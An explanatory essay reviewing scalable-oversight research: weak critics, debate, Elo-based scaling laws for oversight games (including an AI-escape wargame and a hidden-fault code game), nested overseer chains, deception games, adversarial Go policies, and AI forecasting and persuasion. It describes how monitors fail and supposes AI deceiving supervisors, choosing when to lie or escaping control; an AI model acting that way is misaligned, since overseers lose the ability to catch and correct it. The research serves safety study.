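A weak supervisor may be able to give useful advice on a problem it can't solve. For example, a reader who can't do a calculation might still notice that it ignores one of the problem's conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it.

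With comments from a model about a quarter of its size, the strong model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. In a third test, on 60 competition mathematics problems, a model that solved 40% advised one that solved 71.7%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75.0%. That is an improvement from 43 problems to 45, which could easily be chance.

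The gain on science questions was larger, from 83.8% to 90.4%, when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the strong model's 16 attempts was right. But this is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the 16 answers is right.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the advice, because the comparison didn't include a strong model that revised its answer without comments. Jin and colleagues did test deliberately bad advice. Where they could, they reused comments that had led the strong model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. With 16 attempts, the score on the instructions test was 77.8% with no comments, 88.0% with bad comments and 90.8% with ordinary ones. Most of that gain may therefore have come from the chance to revise. On the science questions, bad comments removed the gain entirely, so the quality of the advice did matter there.

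Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the helpful comments so that it would improve even without a critic. They decided which comments were helpful by checking whether the revised answer was correct. That works for mathematics problems with known solutions, but a supervisor of superhuman work would often have no way to check. Criticizing an answer is easier for the weak model than giving a verdict on it, but this way of training on criticism still requires known correct answers.

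The gap between critic and strong model involved both knowledge and reasoning. The mathematics problems came closest to testing reasoning alone, and they gave the least convincing gain.

### How well small models stand in for people

Using small models in place of human supervisors may make some forms of supervision look safer than they would be with people. Burns and colleagues found that large student models were surprisingly bad at copying a small teacher model's mistakes, and the largest copied them least. Human mistakes may be much easier to copy, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are good at predicting what people will say. A superhuman AI could learn to give the answer its supervisors would believe, even when it could give a better one.

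To see how much this could matter, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to each question so that the student could copy it. On average, the PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence method, it fell from about 80% to 5%. This was an extreme case, since no model can predict a person's judgement perfectly, but it suggests that the encouraging results depended partly on a weakness in the students that more capable models may not have.

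GPT-4 had also probably read human discussions of many of the test topics before it saw any weak labels. A superhuman AI's most important knowledge might not appear in anything people have written, which could make it harder to draw out. The photograph experiment only partly addresses this concern. Its strong model had learned from pictures without any labels and still recovered 41.5% of the gap, but people can recognise the objects in the photographs.

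In debates, using small models in place of human supervisors may instead make supervision look worse than it would be with people. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were more accurate than AI judges under every method. The AI judges tended to prefer longer arguments, could change their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and were overconfident. The human judges of debates were somewhat underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time. A company could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the rest.

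The human judges all lacked information, though, so this result doesn't show that people can judge arguments beyond their own reasoning ability. Kenton and colleagues call this a key uncertainty. Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which schoolchildren aged about eight supervise the strongest models. The models in these older debate studies are much less capable than today's best. Khan and colleagues thought the test with a weaker judge was worth repeating with better models, especially on hard science questions, where GPT-4 had often lacked the knowledge to argue well. Stronger debaters might explain the truth more clearly, or they might defend falsehoods that a weak judge can't detect.

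None of these experiments tested an AI that was trying to mislead its supervisor for reasons of its own. Some debaters and consultants argued for false answers, but only because the researchers assigned them those answers. Their honesty training also led them to concede or point out their own errors on many subjects. In consultancy, chance determined when the consultant argued for a false answer, whereas a deceptive AI could choose when to lie, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Burns and colleagues' plan for using their method assumes that the strong model isn't already deceptive when the training begins.

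The experiments also can't include errors that no human can recognise, because people wrote or approved the answer keys. If an answer convinced every expert but was wrong, the researchers would count it as correct. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every careful reader had agreed. This was sensible because they needed to know who was right, but it removed the questions on which human judgement was least reliable. Making the supervisor weaker doesn't solve this, because the researchers can still recognise the errors that fool a small model.

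## Oversight success measured against the size of the gap

The experiments with debates and weak labels compared particular pairs of models and gave no general rule for how fast supervision gets worse as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for such a rule by turning oversight into games with a winner and a loser, so that Elo ratings can predict how often the overseer succeeds.

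### Two ratings for each model

One player, the overseer (called the Guard in the paper), has to catch or stop the other, the adversary (called the Houdini). A model may be better at one role than at the other, so it gets a separate rating for each. The researchers had every model play every other in both roles and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the reply they prefer from two anonymous chatbots.

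The framework assumes that a model's rating in a role, R, depends on its general rating, g, as follows:

R(g) = R₁ if g ≤ g₁

R(g) = R₁ + m(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

R(g) = R₂ if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁ the player is too weak for extra ability to help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every game of chess. Above g₂ extra ability no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Between these plateaus the rating rises in a straight line with slope m, so if m is 0.5, another 100 points of general ability add 50 points in the game.

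Who wins therefore depends on the slopes of the two lines and on which role the game favours, as well as on the general gap.

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a simple counting game, in which players take turns counting upward by one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play the game. The models' ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them, though some of the weaker models did not fit the curve closely.

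### Results from four games

The main experiments used four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In debate, the overseer is the judge. In the code game, the overseer checks a program for a fault that the adversary has hidden in it. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

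| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Code game | Rises slowly | Rises faster than the overseer's | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. Three of the four debate question sets showed the same pattern, but on the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

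The wargame has the lowest success rate, even though its slopes favour the overseer. The estimates allow for intermediate overseers wherever those would help, so a single overseer would succeed at most 9.4% of the time, which means it is at least 390 game points behind the adversary. Since the adversary's rating hardly rises with general ability, it must have had most of that lead before it gained its 400-point advantage in general ability, when the two sides were equally able.

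In the code game, the strongest adversaries won only about half the time even against the weakest overseers, so oversight starts with an advantage, although the slopes favour the adversaries. More capable adversaries won more often only because they more often produced an altered program that worked, and their working programs were no harder to notice than those of weaker adversaries. This part of the rise in win rate might therefore stop once every model can do the basic task.

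Oversight success also fell as the gap grew. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's shorter account of the work, reports near-zero success when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points.

### Chains of overseers

If one overseer can't manage a large gap, several might manage it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. *Superintelligence of the gaps* made much the same proposal, but with only a guess at how reliable each handover would be. Engels and colleagues derive that reliability from the size of the gap between the two models.

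Let D be the whole general gap and n the number of equal steps, so that each adversary is D/n points above its overseer. Let L be the overseer's lead, in game points, over an adversary of the same general ability. If both slopes are 1, the adversary's extra D/n points of general ability give it D/n extra game points, and the overseer's lead shrinks to L − D/n. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the chance for one step multiplied by itself n times:

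P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400))ⁿ

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent. In a single step, the gap cancels the advantage, and the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With five steps, each adversary is only 160 points stronger than its overseer, so the overseer keeps a 640-point advantage and succeeds 97.5% of the time. All five steps succeed about 88% of the time.

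If opponents of equal ability each win half their games, a single overseer 800 points behind succeeds about 1% of the time. Dividing the gap into a chain of five steps leaves the overseer 160 points behind at each step. It then has a 28% chance of winning each game and about a 0.2% chance of winning all five.

| Overseer's lead over an equally able adversary | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
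|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 85% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

In the last row, replacing one large step with a chain of small ones never improves the overseer's chance of success. If the odds against the overseer are a in each of n small steps, they are aⁿ in the one large step. The chain then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + a)ⁿ and the single step with probability 1/(1 + aⁿ). When n is more than one, (1 + a)ⁿ is always larger than 1 + aⁿ, so the chain is less likely to succeed.

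Even in the first row, using too many steps raises the overall risk. An equally able adversary still wins about one game in 101, so every step carries at least that risk, and the risks add up. When a game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general ability.

The reviewer's lead over an equally able system matters most. With a gap of 800 points, two steps are better than one once that lead exceeds about 39 points, but success at that threshold is still only about 1%. For the company with five engineers, adding intermediate models would help much less than finding a form of review that strongly favours the reviewer, of which a proof checker is the extreme example.

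Even an 88% success rate is poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that American nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. For a chain of oversight spanning an 800-point gap to fail that rarely, the overseer would need an advantage of about 2,040 points over an equally capable opponent, which means losing only about one game in 126,000. The risk also recurs if developers build a new generation of AI every year or two. With a 12% chance of failure each time, they would probably fail at least once in six rounds.

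### Whether a model that passes can be trusted

The formula is correct only if every model that passes becomes as reliable an overseer as the fitted line predicts. The games don't test this. Villagers win by identifying the Mafia player, which doesn't make that player more trustworthy. Developers would have to correct a model they caught before letting it supervise its successor, and the experiments don't measure how well they could do that.

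A model might also pass with a flaw that nobody notices. If such flaws doubled the chance of failure at each new step of the five-step chain, that chance would rise from 2.5% at the first step to 39% at the last. Overall success would fall from 88% to 41%, which is lower than with no chain. Engels and colleagues accept that real steps may depend on one another, which could increase or reduce errors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI that improves itself, warns that failures may persist from one system to its successors.

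Dependence between errors isn't always harmful. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies training on answers assembled from smaller ones, considers ten components that are each right 90% of the time. How often the assembled answer is right depends on how much their failures overlap. It is right 90% of the time if all ten fail on the same problems, but never right if each fails on a different tenth of the problems.

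Having several judges check the same output, which is different from using a chain of ever stronger models, can be useless. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges have no more information than the first.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested a real chain of models, though without an adversary. The models learned to solve chess puzzles, and each taught the next larger one. The largest solved 39.1% of the test puzzles after this chain, compared with 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest, which solved 6.9%. When a filter first removed the teachers' less reliable answers, the largest model solved 48.2% after the chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest and 46.1% when it learned from the strongest available teacher.

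So the chain alone added one percentage point, and the filter added much more. But the filter depended on known correct answers, as did the training on criticism that Jin and colleagues tried. The teachers also made mistakes without trying to get them past the filter, as an adversary would.

### Is there one general ability?

A single curve for each role makes sense only if general ability largely determines how well a model oversees or deceives. Other studies of deception games give reasons to doubt that it does.

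Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, also gave models separate ratings for deceiving and detecting. In their 2,054 games with 18 models, five crew members tried to identify two impostors. The leading reasoning models (trained to work through problems before answering) were much better than the others at deceiving but no better at detecting. This is the opposite of the Mafia result, in which overseers gained more from general ability. *WOLF* (2025) lists several other games in which models lied well and detected lies badly.

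Both results may be right, because Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models. If reasoning training improves deception more than detection, lines fitted to older chatbots would give the wrong slopes for newer systems.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, found no consistent advantage for larger models in either role. In their shorter version of Mafia, a villager has to choose between a detective who tells the truth and a Mafia player who lies. Over 14,000 games with ten models, the small Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about the same as guessing. The researchers could predict the Mafia player's chance of winning, p, from three separate abilities:

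ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the Mafia player's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's skill at telling the two players apart. If v is zero, the villager is guessing and p is 50%, no matter how skilled the other two are. A single general rating can't represent a model that is strong in one of these abilities and weak in another.

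An overseer's instructions can matter more than its ability. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models on finding leaks of one customer's data to another. A 20-line program could identify the most obvious leaks every time, but the models averaged 58.9%, where guessing would give 50%. When Xu told them what to check, the average rose to 83.8%. More capable models did not reliably do better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. In Engels and colleagues' framework, the better instruction raised the overseer's line without changing its general ability.

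The rules of a debate can have a similar effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with a weakened judge and three speeches gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and two speeches. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with a single adviser on programming problems. Debate improved the verdicts by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the judge was a smaller model than the debaters, but by 0.033 when the judge was the same size. A large gap can therefore increase debate's advantage over the alternatives, even while making the verdicts worse overall.

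But the best rules may differ from judge to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers settle their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues more broadly that experiments on debate don't carry over to other methods, and proposes comparing methods by how much they favour honest systems over deceptive ones.

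### Role-play and real adversaries

The adversaries in all four games were following instructions. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained to act as adversaries over long periods, but many of the models were proprietary and nobody outside the companies could train them that way. They also note that a model that can describe an escape in a story might be unable to carry one out. The games could instead understate an adversary's ability, since a model playing a part may try less hard than one pursuing its own aim.

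Another problem with the wargame is that its narrator, an AI model, decided what worked. The adversaries' flat ratings might reflect what the narrator judged plausible more than any limit on their ability. The researchers made the rules stricter to see whether more capable adversaries would then do better, but the results changed little.

Debate may look better than it should for a different reason. Its debaters gained nothing from greater general ability in these games, but an adversary could exploit weaknesses in the judge that the games didn't test. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges heard debates that researchers had manipulated to exploit such weaknesses, and judges who reported high confidence were right less than half the time. Confident verdicts were usually right in Khan and colleagues' study, however. A company that acted only on confident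 verdicts would therefore be relying on the debates being fair.

Detecting a problem may also not be enough to prevent harm. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) had one model try to sell another a used car with a hidden defect, while a third model warned the buyer when the seller concealed something. Warned buyers walked away more often, but weaker ones often still accepted bad deals. Under the code game's scoring, the warning would count as a success for the overseer. The five engineers could be in the same position if a monitor told them a change was dangerous but they didn't know enough to repair it.

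### Gaps wider than any tested

The fourteen models that Engels and colleagues used had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points. Every estimate for a 400-point gap therefore extends the fitted lines beyond any pair of models that played, and the estimate for a 1,000-point gap extends them much further. The calculations also assume that neither line reaches its upper plateau, though plateaus did appear in the counting game. If the adversary's line flattened first, oversight would be easier than the estimates suggest. If the overseer's line flattened first, a stronger overseer would do no better, and a chain would stop helping at that point.

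It is also unclear how much ability a gap in chat ratings represents. With a gap of 274 points, voters would prefer the stronger model's reply about 83% of the time, and with a gap of 400, about 91%. People vote partly on style, and two excellent answers to an easy question may look equally good to them. A superintelligence might therefore lead a good chatbot by only a few hundred points in chat ratings but by far more in deceiving an overseer. Engels and colleagues consider the ratings a reasonable but imperfect measure.

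The five engineers also have no rating on this scale. Researchers could estimate one by having people play the overseer's role against the same models, but Xu's result suggests the rating would depend heavily on what those people were told to look for. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoids the need for a general rating by testing each judge's knowledge of the topic before the debate. It also found that people and weaker models respond differently to debate, so a weak model's rating as an overseer may not predict well how people would do in the same role.

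## How far AI exceeds people in games, forecasting, persuasion and research

Chess and Go programs outperform people by more than any model outperformed its overseer in those experiments, and people have played against these programs for years. Games are therefore the clearest evidence of what a large gap in ability looks like and how much of it the weaker side can make up. Researchers disagree about whether such large gaps are possible in most work outside games.

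### How long programs took to pass people

In the 2025 dispute over MIRI's essay, the essay's defender estimated that chess programs took about forty years to go from passable play to beating everyone, and that Go programs took about eight. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years for chess. It counts from 1957, when a program played like a human beginner, at about 800 Elo points, to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. The 1957 rating comes from a diagram with no stated source, so the total is approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than thirty years for Go, from before 1987 to 2017.

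The two figures for Go differ mainly because they start at different levels. The eight-year figure starts in 2009, when programs already played reasonably well. By 2011 one was better than the vast majority of hobbyists. In October 2015 the program AlphaGo beat the European champion, a professional, and about two years later its successors were far beyond any human. People got no practice at dealing with a machine of their own strength during the decades when programs played like beginners. Two years is the most relevant of these figures because a period of near-human AI would begin at roughly the professional level.

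Chess programs kept improving after they passed people. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, while the highest rating any human had reached was 2882. Those ratings imply that the human would score roughly 2% of the points in a match, but the estimate is uncertain because programs and people mostly play in separate pools. AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess performance.

### What an extra rook is worth

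Chess players can offset a difference in skill by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game, which is called giving odds. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, are tuned to play with this handicap. In May 2025, one of them started each game without one of its knights and still beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 points to 2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost thirteen, ten of them in a row (Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, 2025).

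Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, has since reported results at larger handicaps in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
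| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters, with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 14 points to Xiong's 20 |

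Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, although grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at that speed. The next best player scored 25 to 32.

Kaufman estimates that in slow chess games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela if given an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would do so if given an extra knight. Without the extra rook, the 2400-rated player would be 1,158 points behind a program rated 3558 and could expect to score about one point in 800 games. One extra piece can therefore make up for a gap of roughly a thousand rating points. The true figure may be lower, because Leela was playing quickly and up to twelve games at once.

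Extra time also helped people a great deal. Leela moved at about the same speed in Jerusalem as in the fast games, but its opponents had about 24 times as long for a 60-move game. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated that this improved human play by about 600 Elo points. For the company with five engineers, this is a reason to slow the model down and give the engineers time to think. However, extra time helps only people who can use it, and these players were all chess experts.

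A player who starts with an advantage also has to keep it for the whole game. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged by another chess program, and some players with 90% to 92% accuracy lost. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes, and then made up its initial disadvantage.

These are the project's own results against volunteers, with small prizes, and Leela doesn't always win. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match in which he started with an extra knight, as Kaufman notes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

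Chess is also an imperfect model of a conflict with AI. People would start with a much larger advantage than an extra rook, since they own the computers, factories and armies, and they could switch the AI off. But chess players can see every piece and know that none of their own will change sides, and people in a conflict with AI might have neither advantage.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

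People can sometimes beat a much stronger program without any handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late.

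People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, used it to win 14 of 15 games with no computer help during play. It also worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo beats good amateurs, and good amateurs beat the attacker, but the attacker beats KataGo. A single rating for each player can't describe these results, because an Elo rating predicts how a player will do against typical opponents, not against one trained to exploit that player's weaknesses.

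Defending against the attack was difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training the program on positions that contained the trick, training it against a succession of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers won more than three quarters of their games, mostly with variations on the same trick.

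The wins against KataGo are encouraging for people who might face a stronger AI, but the attackers had unusual advantages. They could play an enormous number of practice games against a copy of KataGo that never learned from them, and losing had no consequences. A machine found the weakness before people learned to use it, so people won with the help of AI tools. An AI that could notice the rehearsals, or that had to be beaten on the first attempt, would be much harder to exploit.

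The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants to use a strong AI to check another AI's work. If the five engineers use a trusted model this way, it may still have a blind spot that a weaker model could find, despite its excellent average performance.

### The dispute over a ceiling

Games have fixed rules, and a program can practise them millions of times. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people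 who use AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argues that people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. It also expects few important tasks to resemble chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. People lose at chess largely because they calculate slowly, and most work doesn't depend on fast calculation. Slides by Narayanan with the same title distinguish such computational limits from limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing, and limits on available knowledge, as in medical research. More intelligence might bring little benefit in writing or medical research if people are already close to what the task or the evidence allows.

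Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argue that much of the remaining error in both tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that people are already near the limit.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

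p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 90% will average a Brier score of 0.09, and one who says 80% will average 0.10, where lower is better. No forecast can average below 0.09, so even a perfect forecaster would beat the one who says 80% by only 0.01.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a group a 90% chance, and is right on average. Another has noticed that half of the events are certain and the other half have an 80% chance. The second forecaster's average score is 0.08, which is below the supposedly irreducible 0.09. So human scores alone can't show how accurate forecasts could be.

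The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a similar reply. It accepts that some error is irreducible but says there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It also questions what that level would be, since the best person in a village is usually worse than the best in a city, and new tools keep raising what the best can do. In 1980, an observer might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with exceptional records, and then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

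The project also argues that a large enough difference in intelligence would be obvious even without an agreed scale, just as a large difference in size is. People could disagree about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but nobody seriously doubts that a jumbo jet is.

The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example in forecasting, which may have little room for improvement. The limit could even be exactly where people are now. A reader commented that the reply's examples of steady improvement, such as athletes, show ever smaller gains. This pattern supports some progress beyond today's best people, but not a lead as large as AI's in chess.

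Part of this disagreement is about whether to compare AI with people working alone or with people using the same AI. AI may never far outperform people who use it, but that would be little reassurance if those people added nothing, as in chess. Like Karnofsky, the AI Futures Project argues that AI no smarter than the most brilliant people could be dangerous because of its speed and numbers.

### Forecasting tournaments

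The newest direct comparison supports the view that AI systems and professionals forecast about equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 93.5% of the time.

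AI has improved quickly. The AI team was 11.3 points behind in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 behind in the second quarter of 2025, but only 1.25 behind in spring 2026. The further gain over the summer was too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Adding more AI systems made the team worse, and all 274 together finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Combining many forecasters is therefore useful only if someone can tell which ones to rely on.

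A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the questions are generated automatically from economic, financial and conflict data, where AI's ability to look up past patterns helps greatly. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often require judgement about unusual events. Cassi's was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions too.

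That change had come within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave Brier scores on the market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI in the spring. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its main objection, made in *Not So Fast*, is sound. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. The institute acknowledges that these estimates get less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournament doesn't have this problem, because its professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same season.

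The market questions may also measure something other than forecasting skill. Forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions did worse than if they had copied that price. None reliably did better after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their scores may therefore be nearly equal mainly because both stayed close to the market price.

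Other evidence suggests that AI and the best human forecasters are close. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best professionals were still slightly ahead and that AI would draw level in about six months. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that on 20 August an AI system was leading another Metaculus contest, with AI in five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes more cautiously that claims of parity haven't been tested rigorously enough to rule out chance or leakage, in which a system sees information from after the date of the forecast.

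Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people has held so far, because AI has at most matched them. But its rapid approach to parity fits both sides of the dispute. AI should now level off close to human performance if people are near the limit, and should otherwise pass them and keep improving, as it did in chess. The next few seasons will be much more informative than all the earlier ones.

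Even if AI only ever matched professional forecasters in accuracy, it could forecast far more questions. Ten professionals can study only so many, while a company could run copies of an AI system on thousands a day. A government or company that did this would have good forecasts for many small decisions for which nobody would hire a superforecaster.

### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion is harder to test, because a convincing experiment would have to get people to do something that is bad for them. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a Google DeepMind study on these grounds. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they were asked to make only a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so their donations are weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

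In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. The human debaters had no particular training, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

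*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the prediction. Its 1,242 participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who would earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and human persuaders lowered it by about 8.

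The participants who gave wrong answers lost money, so Claude persuaded them to act against their interest, but they didn't know they were doing so. Misleading someone about a quiz question is very different from persuading a guard to open a door the guard knows must stay shut. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they weren't professionals. The study is therefore evidence against a weak form of the prediction, with small stakes and amateur rivals, and leaves the stronger form open.

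More capable AI could also be more persuasive, but training and instructions matter too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company could therefore increase its model's margin over people in persuasion without making the model more intelligent.

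All three experiments used models much older than today's best, and none compared AI with exceptionally persuasive people. The AI Futures Project suggests that someone who had seen only their own village might not have predicted charisma like that of Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Even a small average effect could matter if a message reaches enough people. If it changes the vote of one person in a hundred, sending it to ten million people changes 100,000 votes, though opponents with similar AI would send messages of their own.

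### Research

AI's margin over the best human specialists is clearest in research. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one example. Also in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how objects such as points and lines can be arranged. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but abandoned that view partly because the models had solved important open problems.

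AI's lead over people in research is hard to measure because an unsolved problem has no human score to compare with, and the number of years it stayed open depends partly on how many people worked on it. Famous conjectures give the best evidence, since generations of experts had strong reasons to try to solve them. Even so, those experts didn't have today's AI, and Claude worked with a mathematician on the Riemann proof.

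In a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, the best entries had scored around 40 out of 100 or below on the hardest proteins for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored close to 90 in 2020. The earlier entrants were experts using computers and their own programs, so this compares AlphaFold with people who already had tools.

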